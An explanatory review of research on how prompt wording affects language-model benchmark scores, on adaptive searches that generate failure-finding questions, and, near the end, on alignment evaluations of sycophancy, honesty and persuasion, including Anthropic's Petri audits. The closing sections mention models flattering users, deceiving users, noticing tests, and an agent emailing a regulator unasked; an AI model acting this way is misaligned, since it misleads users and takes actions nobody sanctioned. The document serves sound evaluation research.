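A single edit changed the order of the six open models in 63% of cases, where a case is one edit on one benchmark. One swap between neighbours counts as a change, so this figure overstates the disruption. The researchers also calculated a rank correlation, which is about 0.94 after one such swap. Without solved examples, it averaged between 0.80 and 0.91 for 13 of the 15 edits, which corresponds to a few small swaps. Quotation marks and line breaks disturbed the order more, with averages of 0.67 and 0.63. Rerunning the unaltered questions might also swap models with similar scores, but Romanou and colleagues give no figure for that.

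The performance of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B declined fairly steadily as the number of typos increased, while adding more spaces and line breaks had small, irregular effects. Adding more quotation marks sometimes caused a sharp drop.

Real messages often have several faults at once. To imitate this, the researchers gave Qwen3 8B MMLU questions with two edits each. Some pairs of edits cut accuracy by about 45 points, far more than either edit alone, and the order of the edits mattered. The second edit rarely offset the loss caused by the first. Because this experiment used one small model that was already unusually sensitive to quotation marks, the size of the drop may differ in other models.

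Two further benchmarks required written solutions. On HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, word-level edits cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied broken words, such as "i nt" for "int", into their programs, which then wouldn't run. They failed to repair the text, but it is debatable whether splitting names in code preserves the prompt's meaning. On GSM8K, padding cut Qwen's score from 65.1% to 20.5%, while augmentation raised Llama's from 53.8% to 65.6%. Both models' unedited scores were below the 72% that the much smaller Phi-4 mini scored in Golsefid's test, so the prompts or the scoring probably suited them badly even before the edits.

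### Separating hard questions from sensitive ones

A model can get a question wrong because it is hard or because the wording happened to be unlucky. Romanou and colleagues try to separate these causes with a variance decomposition. Suppose a model answers three questions under four variants each, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 | Average |
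|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Question B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Question C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Half of the 12 answers are right, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The decomposition splits it into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_D(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D])}_{\text{between questions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)]}_{\text{within questions}}$$

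Here $Y$ is the score for one answer, $D$ is the question and $P$ is the variant. The first part is the variance of the three question averages (1, 0 and 0.5), which is 1/6. The second part is the average of the variances within each question (0 for A, 0 for B and 0.25 for C), which is 1/12. The model's brittleness score is the share of the total variance that the method attributes to the prompt, which is 1/12 divided by 1/4, or one third.

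The same table could appear even if the wording had no effect and the model had a 50% chance of answering question C correctly every time. Two right answers and two wrong ones are the most likely result of four runs, and they would again give a score of one third. Other results give lower scores, so the average is about a quarter with four variants, but it approaches one third as the number of variants grows. The model would look brittle although no variant was harder for it than any other.

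Repeated runs solve this problem by splitting the within-question part in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_D[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)] \;\rightarrow\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D[\operatorname{Var}_P(\mathbb{E}_R[Y \mid D,P])]}_{\text{prompt}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D,P}[\operatorname{Var}_R(Y \mid D,P)]}_{\text{repeated runs}}$$

$R$ is the run. If the model always answers question C correctly under variants 1 and 2 and never under 3 and 4, the prompt term is 1/12 and the run term is zero. If it has a 50% chance under every variant, the prompt term is zero and the run term is 1/12. A tester who runs each variant once can measure only the sum of the two terms. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so they describe their prompt share as an upper bound on the variance that wording causes.

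By this measure, edits account for about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. Harsher edits would raise these shares for every model.

MMLU and GPQA both have prompt shares above one half. The researchers suggest that models are now similarly competent on these benchmarks, so they differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. Guessing seems at least as likely an explanation for GPQA, whose questions are at graduate level. A model that doesn't know the answer still has to choose an option, and almost any edit could change its choice. If it guessed on every question, nearly all the variance would fall within questions and be counted as part of the prompt share.

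### Training models to be less sensitive

Training a model on several wordings of each task might make it less sensitive to wording. Su and colleagues tried something similar by training a small Llama model on conversations with randomly varied separators. The model remained just as sensitive, perhaps because those conversations contained no sets of solved examples.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Potsdam, examines how such training updates the model's parameters. For each wording, the training program calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each parameter to improve the model's answers. The usual method averages these gradients. In Llama 3.2 1B, the gradients for at least two wordings had opposite signs on 57% of the parameters, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the gradients' magnitude.

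One of the thesis's two new methods, Prompt-TIES, combines the gradients differently. For each wording, it discards the smallest 20% of the changes. For each parameter, it then finds the direction with the greatest total weight and averages only the changes in that direction. The other method, Prompt-DARE, discards changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate, but otherwise works the same way.

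Sadrieh trained four models on up to 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with different kinds of task. The main measure of sensitivity was the variance of each example's score across wordings, excluding examples that the model never solved. The new methods roughly halved this variance in the two smallest models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B. Accuracy fell somewhat for Llama but not for Qwen. The methods had no such advantage for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Sadrieh trained these two models with LoRA, which saves memory by training only small sets of added parameters, so either the models' size or LoRA could explain the difference.

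Lower variance can also mean that a model is wrong more consistently. On four of six especially unstable examples, Prompt-TIES made the small Llama model give the same answer to every wording, but in one of those four the answer was wrong. The new methods also did not do best on the worst wording of each dataset. Shuffling all the wordings together during training gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models.

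In the thesis, a wording that helped with one example often hurt with another, so choosing one good wording is unlikely to be enough. On average, 54% of the gap between an example's best and worst wording had nothing to do with some wordings being better overall.

### Whether size and reasoning help

Larger models within a family usually lose somewhat less accuracy when words are damaged. In the *Brittlebench* results, the worst word-level edit lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy by 9.4 points at 8B and 7.1 at 70B. For Qwen3, the drop was 9.3 points at 4B, 8.5 at 8B and 7.5 at 32B. Larger models were not consistently better at handling layout changes. Padding lowered Qwen3's accuracy by 7.2 points at 4B, 16.5 at 8B and 5.4 at 32B. In the separator experiment, moving from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B narrowed the gap slightly on MMLU but widened it from 29 to 40 points on a test of common-sense questions.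 Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 lost less accuracy than the open models from padding, but a similar amount from damaged words.

Writing out its reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate but only slightly less sensitive to noise. Romanou and colleagues tested the model on clean questions and on versions with typos, deleted small words and extra spaces. The noise lowered accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21% (2.79 points) without written reasoning, and from 93.02% to 90.64% (2.38 points) with it. The 0.41-point difference is statistically significant but only about 15% of the drop without reasoning. (The paper reports 17%, which doesn't match its figures.) Noise also lowered the quality of the reasoning, as judged by GPT-5, and worse reasoning went with more wrong answers.

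Claude answered 92% of clean questions correctly in the reasoning analysis, compared with 78.6% in the main results. One reason is that the reasoning analysis left out questions for which a program couldn't extract an answer. It also counted every question equally, while the main results give each benchmark equal weight. The same three edits lowered accuracy more in the main results, by an average of 5.1 points, so unreadable answers may have caused part of that drop.

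Models trained to reason also did better on the Alice puzzles but still weren't fully reliable. Nezhurina and colleagues tested them on a version about friends instead of siblings, with six number pairs. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59%, and its success rate still varied strongly between pairs. It had scored 97% on a benchmark of much harder mathematics. OpenAI's o1-preview varied much less, but the researchers couldn't rule out that it had seen similar puzzles in training. Their paper lists o3-mini among the strongly fluctuating models in one place but describes its fluctuations as weak in another.

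The studies cover these models and settings:

| Study | Models | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Sclar and colleagues | LLaMA-2, Falcon, GPT-3.5 | No reasoning models |
| Nezhurina and colleagues | Many, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o1-mini, o3-mini | Ordinary and reasoning models |
| Su and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, GPT-4o | No reasoning models |
| Romanou and colleagues | Llama 3.1 and 3.3, Qwen3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 at its minimal setting; Claude with and without written reasoning |
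| Sadrieh | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen3, all up to 8B | No comparison of reasoning settings |

None of the five includes a model released since mid-2026. The GPT-5 figures are an especially poor guide to current reasoning models, because the minimal reasoning setting gives the model little chance to work out what a damaged question means before it answers. In Golsefid's test, typing errors had almost no effect on the performance of o4-mini, which does reason before answering, but that test used grade-school maths problems and different noise. A fair comparison would run one model on the same noisy questions at several reasoning settings, repeating each prompt.

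## Searching for failures with generated prompts

A program that writes its own questions can look beyond the seed prompts of a noise sweep, but it has more work to do for each question. Most such programs repeat five steps:

1. The generator proposes a prompt, such as the question about the night train and the clock change.
2. The program establishes the correct answer. For the train, a few lines of code can add 3 hours and 25 minutes to 22:50 and take off the extra hour, which gives 01:15.
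3. The program sends the prompt to the target model.
4. The scorer compares the output with the correct answer.
5. The program uses the result to choose the next prompt. If the model answered 02:15, the next question might put the clocks forward instead of back. If it answered 01:15, the program might change the subject.

The last step makes the search adaptive. Without it, the program would draw questions at random, which is called uniform sampling if every option is equally likely.

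Testers usually work with a fixed budget, such as 500 queries to the target model. Questions on new topics may reveal unsuspected weaknesses, while variants of a question the model failed help to show what went wrong. Asking 500 different questions once each tests the widest range of inputs but can't separate reliable failures from occasional ones. Asking 25 questions 20 times each makes that distinction possible but tests far fewer inputs. Checking the answers more carefully also costs money that could have paid for more questions.

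### How ProbeLLM chooses its next question

ProbeLLM, which Huang and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, handles this trade-off with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from board-game programs. It first asks the target model questions from an existing benchmark until it has collected a set number of failures. These failures are the starting points of two trees, one for the broad mode and one for the local mode. Each new question becomes a branch below the question that led to it.

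In the broad mode, the program uses an embedding model to group the questions asked so far by similarity. It then shows the generator the most central question from each group, so that the generator can avoid those topics. In the local mode, the generator sees only the question it has to vary.

In each round, the program picks one of the trees and works its way down. At every fork, it calculates a score for each branch $v$ below the current point $u$ and follows the highest:

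$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{E(v)}{N(v)} + \beta \sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

$N(v)$ is the number of times the program has visited branch $v$ to add a question, and $E(v)$ is the number of those questions that the target model got wrong. $N(u)$ is the number of visits to the fork $u$. The first term favours branches that have produced many failures, and the second favours branches the program has rarely tried. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between them.

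Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the program has visited a fork six times. One branch has produced 3 failures in 5 visits, and the other has produced none in its single visit:

$$\frac{3}{5} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 6}{5}} \approx 1.20 \qquad\qquad \frac{0}{1} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 6}{1}} \approx 1.34$$

The program chooses the second branch, although that branch has never produced a failure, because one visit gives little evidence about it. If the new question also gets a correct answer, the second branch's score falls to 0.99 and the first branch's rises slightly to 1.22, so the program goes back to the first. With $\beta$ at 0.5, it would have chosen the first branch straight away.

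The program descends until it reaches a question that still has room for another follow-up. After the target model answers the new follow-up, the program updates the counts for every branch along the path.

The generator can search the web and run Python code, both to write a question and to work out or check its answer. If the code fails, the generator receives the error message and can try again up to three times. If the code still fails, the program discards the question and doesn't count it toward the budget, so the budget omits the work done on discarded questions.

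In the main runs, GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and judged the target models' answers. A model may miss its own mistakes, and the tools reduce but don't remove this risk.

### From failures to descriptions

After the search, GPT-5.2 describes how each wrong answer differs from the correct one. The embedding model then processes each question with its description, so similar mistakes can end up close together even if their topics differ. The clustering program HDBSCAN finds dense groups of failures and leaves out isolated ones.

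A language model describes each group after reading a few failures from its centre and a few from its edge. Each failure from the edge comes with the most similar question that the target model answered correctly. For example, the target model might fail when the clocks go back during a journey but succeed when they go back the night before. This contrast suggests that it has trouble when the clocks change between departure and arrival. From the failures alone, the language model might conclude that the target model is bad at timetables in general.

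Huang and colleagues give two examples of these descriptions. The first concerns long chains of operations on 32-bit numbers, in which a small early mistake, such as shifting the digits one place too far, makes the final value wrong. Someone else could write new questions of that kind from the description. The second is less convincing. It comes from a request to design a database for a public library, and the target model's mistakes included storing authors' names in two places. That is a real flaw, but many designs would be acceptable, so the request doesn't really have the single well-defined answer that the search is supposed to require.

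### ProbeLLM's results and their reliability

The researchers tested 12 models. They ran a search of 100 questions from each of five benchmarks, which were MMLU, TruthfulQA, SuperGLUE (language understanding), HellaSwag (common sense) and MBPP (short programming tasks). Error rates ranged from 31% for GPT-OSS-20B on one benchmark to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B on another. The paper also gives the share of failures that the clustering program left out for five of the models:

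| Target model | Average error rate | Range over five benchmarks | Failures left unclustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40% | 35–47% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59% | 50–68% | 51% |
| Ministral 14B | 65% | 62–70% | 38% |
| GPT-4o mini | 67% | 56–76% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 71–90% | 37% |

These rates aren't directly comparable across models, because each search adapted to its own target. With 100 questions, each rate also has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points. GPT-4o mini's error rate on questions grown from MBPP was 76% in one of the paper's experiments and 65% in another.

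Between a third and a half of the failures therefore belong to no group. Some may be chance errors, and others may be the only examples found of a real weakness. The groups also depend partly on the clustering settings. The researchers tried a range of settings on four models and found that pairs of failures grouped together under at least one setting stayed together, on average, under 55% to 82% of the settings, depending on the model. They call this consistently high, but at the lower end the average pair is separated under nearly half of the settings.

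Five computer science students, four doctoral and one undergraduate, checked samples of the output. They rated 93.6% of the questions as answerable, 96.4% as unambiguous and 93.6% of the reference answers as correct. They also agreed with every verdict of the judging model that they checked. However, they saw the same reference answers as the model, so an incorrect one could have misled both. They may also have struggled with specialist subjects such as hyperfine splitting, a spectroscopy topic that one group of GPT-5.2's failures was about.

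The 6.4% of answer keys that are wrong matter more for stronger models. If the target model correctly answered every question that has a wrong key, those questions would make up 8% of the failures at Llama's 80% error rate and 16% at Grok's 40%.

Wrong keys may also explain an odd result from two other generators. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing the questions, the average error rate was 31% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 32% for GPT-5.2, 41% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 55% for the small model Ministral 8B. With the older Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 56%, 46%, 56% and 61%. Huang and colleagues conclude that Llama exposed more failures. Llama may have asked harder questions, but a weaker generator will probably also write more wrong answer keys, which raise the measured error rate most for models that are usually right. This fits the results, in which the three stronger models' rates rose by 14 to 25 points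 and Ministral's by only 6. An audit of the Llama questions alone could show whether wrong keys caused the increase.

ProbeLLM's questions produced error rates of 71% to 90% on Llama 3.1 8B, much higher than those of two earlier methods. AutoDetect, which names topics the model seems weak on and writes harder questions about them, reached 38% to 67%, and PAIR, the attack method mentioned earlier, reached 35% to 46%. The comparison was uneven, though. ProbeLLM started from questions the model had already failed, while the others started from a random sample. This version of PAIR also stopped rewriting a question as soon as the model gave an acceptable answer, so many of its attempts ended with an acceptable answer, which lowered its error rate.

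Generating and marking a question cost at most 9.7 cents on average, so a search of 500 questions cost less than $50 per target model.

Huang and colleagues also offer a proof that local search can confirm a failure mode, but the result holds even if the model is no weaker in that area than in any other. They assume that the model fails on each question near a known failure with a probability of at least $p$. The chance of finding another failure among $n$ independent variants is then at least $1-(1-p)^n$, which approaches 1 as $n$ grows for any $p$ above zero. For example, a model that fails 2% of the time on every topic has an 87% chance of failing at least once on 100 variants.

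### Following errors through Wikipedia

ProbeLLM has to establish an answer for each question it generates, but a search that starts from a trusted text can take the answers from that text. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested one such method, stochastic error ascent, on eight models in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*. Its trusted text is English Wikipedia, with 28.8 million paragraphs.

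The program starts with 40 paragraphs chosen at random from 13 subject categories. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about each paragraph and rephrases them, giving 25 per paragraph. If the target model gets more than half of these wrong, the program labels the paragraph a "source error". The program then looks for paragraphs similar to the source errors, first by comparing whole articles and then by comparing paragraphs within the closest articles. It picks 40 of the results at random and repeats the process.

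The program also records which paragraphs led to which. If the failing paragraphs that descend from a source error have an average error rate below 50%, the program stops using that source. Requiring errors on 25 questions, some of them rewordings of one another, also makes it less likely that one unlucky wording will misdirect the search.

On sets of 2,000 questions, the average error rate was 38%, compared with 30% for AutoBencher, an earlier program that builds a test from articles on a given topic. The paper also reports finding 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery for the same budget. That ratio means little, because the paper counts failed paragraphs for one method and failed tasks for the other.

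A full 20-step search used about 20,000 multiple-choice questions. Writing them cost about $30. Answering them cost between $0.35 for GPT-4o mini and $48 for DeepSeek-R1, which produced almost 20 million tokens of output, mostly reasoning.

Five students checked 1,000 questions against the paragraphs and found every answer correct. This is good evidence that the answer keys match Wikipedia, but not that the questions make sense to someone who hasn't seen the paragraph. "In which year did the club win its first title?" would pass the check, although nobody could answer it without knowing which club.

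Song and colleagues also tested each model on the questions collected by searches on the other models. DeepSeek-V3 got 49% of the questions from its own search right, and Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B did little better on them, with 53% and 51%. That search seems to have found facts that are hard for models in general, perhaps because they are obscure. The questions from the search on GPT-4o were more specific to that model, which scored 60% on them, while four other large models scored 63% to 69%.

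### Writing new tasks from a model's mistakes

In the searches so far, the generator receives the target model's questions and results. In *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) also give it the target's written reasoning. Their generator, a second language model called the profiler, reads a set of questions from an existing benchmark with the target's reasoning, and is told which answers were right. It suggests a weakness, such as confusing a repeated claim with a true one, and writes new questions to test for that weakness.

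The program keeps only questions that the target gets wrong. A judging model checks correctness, and an embedding model measures variety. The program then groups the remaining questions and summarizes each group in a sentence, which the researchers call a task. They report hundreds of tasks in areas such as law, forecasting and truthfulness.

Reading the target's reasoning helped GPT-4o, as profiler, write harder legal questions. It didn't help with questions about politeness or common misconceptions, perhaps because the target's reasoning on those reveals less about its weaknesses. The profilers reported that OpenAI's o3-mini had trouble with legal questions full of hypotheticals and was more likely to accept a false statement if the prompt repeated it. They also reported that GPT-4o sometimes confused old law with current law.

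The answers to forecasting questions aren't known yet, so the researchers checked whether the model's probabilities were consistent with one another. The results depended heavily on the profiler. With GPT-4o as the target, questions written by DeepSeek-R1 produced an average inconsistency score of 0.62, compared with 0.33 for questions by Llama 3.1 70B. A low score may therefore mean only that the profiler was weak.

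Questions aimed at a strong model usually caused errors in weaker ones too, so many of the tasks describe questions that are hard for models in general rather than weaknesses specific to one model. Brown and colleagues look for model-specific weaknesses by ranking a task higher if the pattern of scores across models differs from the pattern on the original benchmark. A task that weak models can do but o3-mini can't would rank near the top.

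Keeping only wrong answers makes the descriptions less reliable, whereas ProbeLLM can at least use nearby successes when writing its descriptions. If a profiler finds 20 legal questions with hypotheticals that o3-mini gets wrong, the summary will mention hypotheticals even if the model gets most such questions right. The method also uses a fairly large number of input tokens, about a million for 50 usable questions, and Brown and colleagues say the resulting sets are small and noisy compared with ordinary benchmarks.

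### Searching combinations of noise and missing information

A search can also apply ready-made edits to a prompt instead of inventing questions. This is useful when a prompt can be altered in several ways at once, because the number of combinations grows quickly. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) uses adaptive stress testing, a method engineers had previously applied to aircraft collision-avoidance systems.

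The target models drove a car in a simulator. Each prompt described the surrounding traffic, and the model replied with one of five actions: change lane left, change lane right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The program could hide any of four kinds of sensor reading (position, speed, acceleration and lane) as long as at least one remained, which allows 15 combinations. It could also add noise to the readings, shuffle the details, remove the solved examples and choose between a cautious and an aggressive driving instruction. These four two-way choices bring the total to 15 × 16 = 240 settings.

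For each setting, the program asked the model for five decisions and measured how much they varied. A tree search then looked for edits that increased the variation. In another version, the search looked for decisions that scored badly in the simulator, such as those that led to crashes. Neither measure requires anyone to write down the correct answers beforehand.

Many of these edits change the prompt's meaning. A driver who can no longer see the other cars' positions has good reason to be unsure, so varied decisions are not necessarily a fault. Knowing where decisions vary still helps engineers, who could hand control to a simpler system when the relevant sensors fail.

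The researchers tested three small open models in 20 traffic situations each. They ran one search over all 240 settings and two smaller searches that visited about 60. A setting counted as unstable if the five decisions included at least three different actions. When the searches targeted variation, 45% or 46% of all settings were unstable, as were 43% to 47% of those the smaller searches visited. The share differed much more between models than between searches, ranging from about 60% for Llama 3.2 3B to about 24% for Qwen3 8B in the full searches.

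Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the smaller searches are an efficient substitute for the full one. The figures support using a quarter of the settings to estimate the overall share of unstable settings. But 60 settings drawn at random would also have been about 45% unstable on average. A search good at finding unstable settings should have found a higher share than that, and the smaller searches barely exceeded it.

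They also used the results to predict when a model would be unstable in new traffic situations. The predictions scored between 45% and 88%, depending on the model and the search, on a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect prediction scores 100%. The researchers note that the method reveals little about a model that is unreliable whatever the prompt.

### Keeping the worst case in every cell

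A search that rewards failures tends to keep finding the same few kinds of prompt. Grid-based search prevents this by giving each kind its own place in the results. The tester chooses two properties of a prompt and divides the range of each into levels, so that each pair of levels forms one cell of a grid. For the pencil question, the properties might be the share of misspelt words and the number of irrelevant sentences, with five levels each, giving 25 cells. The best-known version is MAP-Elites.

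The program starts with a few prompts and places each in the cell that matches its properties. It then repeatedly picks a stored prompt, alters it, tests the new version and works out which cell it belongs in. If that cell is empty, or if the new prompt produces a worse result than the one stored there, the program keeps the new prompt. It never compares a prompt with 30% of its words misspelt to one with 10%, so it keeps the worst example it has found at each combination of levels.

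The resulting map shows where the program found failures and where it looked without finding any. But the tester has to choose the axes in advance, and a weakness that depends on something else, such as the size of the numbers, will be scattered across the map. Keeping the worst result also makes each cell look worse the more often the program tries it. A fair map therefore also needs the number of attempts in each cell and their average result.

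*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) studies safety failures using a grid of 625 cells. It reports results above its harm threshold in 370 cells for Llama 3 8B, 146 for GPT-OSS-20B and none for GPT-5 Mini.

### Whether adaptive search beats uniform sampling

All these methods rely on past failures being a good guide to new ones. If they aren't, a tester could save effort by drawing questions at random. Huang and colleagues don't test whether this is true for ProbeLLM, because none of their experiments keeps the generator and replaces the selection formula with random choice.

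*Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (Li, 2026), a preprint from May 2026, directly compares uniform sampling with an adaptive method called CAPS. Li wrote 12 short reasoning problems, later expanded to 18. Each prompt had three additions: one of three answer instructions, one of three distraction options (including none) and one of three reading instructions, so each problem had 27 versions. Uniform sampling chose among these with equal probability. CAPS made an addition more likely after it had appeared in a prompt that the target model got wrong. Both methods used the same problems, models and number of queries.

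A wrong answer counted only after a review had confirmed that the prompt still asked the same question, that the program had read the model's final answer correctly and that this answer was really wrong. The review removed four of 65 apparent failures. These are the ones that remained:

| Experiment | Queries per method | Confirmed failures, adaptive | Confirmed failures, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
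| 12 problems, three models | 135 | 15 | 17 |
| 18 problems, Qwen2.5 7B | 45 | 2 | 3 |
| 18 problems, Qwen2.5 7B, no preset preferences | 96 | 13 | 11 |

Over the three experiments, the adaptive method found 30 failures in 276 queries and uniform sampling found 31. The two methods also found mostly the same failing prompts. In the last experiment, 11 of the 12 distinct failing prompts turned up under both methods. Li concludes that the study shows no advantage for the adaptive method.

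This is a weak test of adaptive search in general, because CAPS adapted very little. A single failure raises the score of each addition in the prompt from 0 to 0.05. Halfway through a run with no preset preferences, this raises the addition's probability from 33.3% to 35.5%. CAPS also chose problems at random throughout, so it couldn't spend more queries on the difficult ones. The samples were also small enough that the test could have missed a useful advantage. Even if all the queries were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 percentage points, while the failure rate was only 11%.

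Song and colleagues found the opposite on Wikipedia. When they chose paragraphs at random instead of searching for similar ones, the overall error rate hardly rose over 20 steps on any of the four models they tried, whereas it climbed steadily with the full method. Searching for similar paragraphs without dropping the unproductive sources gave results in between.

The two studies are compatible. Li's problems had at most 486 versions, and random choice finds the failures in such a small space fairly soon. Wikipedia has millions of paragraphs, and a model that does poorly on one obscure football league probably does poorly on others. Adaptive search should help most when failures are uncommon and similar to each other, and when the program can measure that similarity. In the driving experiments, nearly half of the settings were unstable, so even a perfect search could only have about doubled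 the share of tested settings that were unstable.

For a fair comparison, adaptive and uniform search need the same starting questions, generator, answer checks, target settings and stopping rule. The budget should include writing and discarding questions as well as querying the target model. Because luck can affect a search's results, each method needs several runs with different random seeds, and the tester should compare the totals for whole runs.

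The choice of measure matters as much. A program that generates 50 versions of the night-train question can produce a very high error rate while finding only one weakness. Counting different kinds of failure is better, but both methods must contribute the same number of failures to the clustering, because more failures tend to produce more groups. Huang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.86 between a model's error rate and its number of groups, which they take as a sign that weaker models fail in more varied ways. The correlation could instead reflect the larger number of failures collected from those models.

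Reviewers also need to check the failures from each method separately, without knowing which method produced them, because an adaptive search will focus on questions with wrong answer keys as strongly as on questions that expose real weaknesses. Suppose 5% of a generator's questions involve clock changes, and the generator supplies the wrong answer key for all of them. The target model answers these correctly and fails 10% of the other questions. In 1,000 queries, uniform sampling reports about 145 failures, of which 95 are real. An adaptive search that spends half its queries on clock changes reports about 550, of which only 50 are real. Without the review, the adaptive search would look nearly four times as good, although it found about half as many real failures. Even the real failures still need retesting, because most are single wrong answers.

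## Probing for unwanted behaviour when there is no answer key

Suppose Mia tells the target model that she is leaving her job to sell hand-painted pencils for $40 each, and asks whether this is a good idea. To test whether the model flatters her, a tester has to write down what counts as flattery and have a judging model apply that definition to each reply, because there is no correct answer for a program to compare the reply with. The same is true of deception and of harmful initiative, such as an AI agent emailing a regulator when nobody asked it to.

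Many results depend on how the behaviour is defined. A reply that admires the painting and then explains that nobody will pay $40 for it is flattery if flattery means praising the plan, but not if it means endorsing a plan without mentioning an obvious flaw. Published definitions of noticing a test also differ. A rubric in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts any explicit mention of a test, even "this might be a test". Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) use a narrower definition in *Bloom*, which requires the model to identify correctly that the interaction's real purpose is to test it. Rates measured with these two definitions aren't comparable.

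It is also harder to tell whether a perturbation is harmless. A typo in the pencil question leaves the answer at 31, but if Mia adds that shops have already ordered 500 of her pencils, encouraging her may be the right thing to do. If a paraphrase makes her sound desperate, a good reply might be gentler, and a judge could mistake the gentleness for flattery. Checking validity therefore means judging whether the right behavior has changed, which is usually a matter of opinion.

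### Rewording three alignment evaluations

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. In 2026, a small team on a research training programme spent five days testing how much the results of such evaluations depend on wording. The final run cost about $80 in model fees.

The team used three evaluations: MASK, which tests honesty; APE, which tests whether a model tries to persuade people; and one of its own for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them. GPT-4o gave a yes-or-no judgment on each MASK and APE answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored sycophancy from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variants of each original prompt, some of which applied the same change at different strengths. The team sorted the types of change into tiers by how much it expected each to matter, from typos and formatting up to sentiment and framing.

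They ran each original prompt 20 times as a control, and each variant four times. To keep the number of runs manageable, they used only two original prompts from MASK, two from APE and three for sycophancy. This gave 868 answers for each of the 14 models, or about 12,000 in total. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.8.

The team expected more capable models to change less and higher tiers to have larger effects, but found no clear sign of either. The main exception was that presenting a request as hypothetical consistently raised sycophancy scores, though less in more capable models. The weaker Llama models produced much of that correlation with capability. With 26 variants and three evaluations, there are 78 average changes, about four of which would be significant by chance, and the team acknowledges that it may be cherry-picking. A hypothetical question may also deserve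 a different answer, since agreeing that an imaginary person's plan sounds fun is less harmful than telling Mia to resign.

### What an average near zero can hide

Suppose a variant makes seven models 30 points more sycophantic and the other seven 30 points less. The average change is zero, although every model changed a lot. Changes can also cancel out within one model if a variant makes it less honest but less sycophantic.

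A tester can detect such shifts by averaging their sizes regardless of direction, which gives 30 points in this example. Random variation between runs also makes this average positive, so the tester has to compare it with the differences between repeated runs of the original prompt.

The team compared how much each of the 14 models changed when the prompt was reworded with how much it changed when the original prompt was repeated. On sycophancy, rewording produced the larger change in almost all of the models. If each model were equally likely to go either way, 13 or more would show this result less than once in 1,000 times. On honesty and persuasion, rewording produced the larger change in only a majority of models. This is weak evidence, because nine or more out of 14 would show that result by chance 21% of the time. If both sides of the comparison used the same number of runs, the data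 suggest that the near-zero average hides real shifts in sycophancy, but they leave the question open for honesty and persuasion.

The study was too small to detect moderate effects on those two evaluations. For one model, each variant produced eight verdicts, which the team compared with 40 from the original prompts. If the behaviour occurs half the time, the difference has a margin of error of about 38 percentage points. Averaging over 14 such models reduces that margin to about 10 points. Many models also scored close to 0 or 1, which left little room for the score to change in one direction.

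Despite the unclear results, the team recommends that evaluators routinely vary their prompts. This is reasonable because evaluators who use a single wording can't distinguish a general tendency from a reaction to that wording. Adding original prompts would probably be the most useful improvement, since 26 variants of the same two questions are weak evidence about honesty in general. The team also had not yet measured how much error the generated variants and the judges introduced.

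### Audits in which a model plays the user

Some behaviors appear only over a long conversation or when the model can use tools. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source program that generates such situations. The researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario, which the target model never sees. One of them asks for a user who believes that their doctor is poisoning them and who may be paranoid. An audit then has three steps:

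1. A language model called the auditor invents the details, including the target's standing instructions and any tools it can use.
2. The auditor talks to the target over many turns, writing the user's messages and making up the tools' results. It can also go back to an earlier point and try something else.
3. A judge reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on each of a list of behaviors.

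The first release had 111 seed instructions and 36 scores. Anthropic tested 14 models, with five models taking turns as auditor and judge, so each target received 2,775 sets of scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates.

Anthropic makes the Claude models, so using judges from several companies was a sensible precaution. GPT-5 rated itself and two other OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did, and o4-mini tended to give scores of either 1 or 10. When one judge scored the same transcript twice, the correlation between its scores was typically only 0.75 to 0.85. Anthropic also warns that the scores are rarely meaningful in absolute terms, because they depend on how many of the scenarios try to provoke each behavior. For example, an average deception score of 0.2 doesn't mean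 that a model deceives one user in five.

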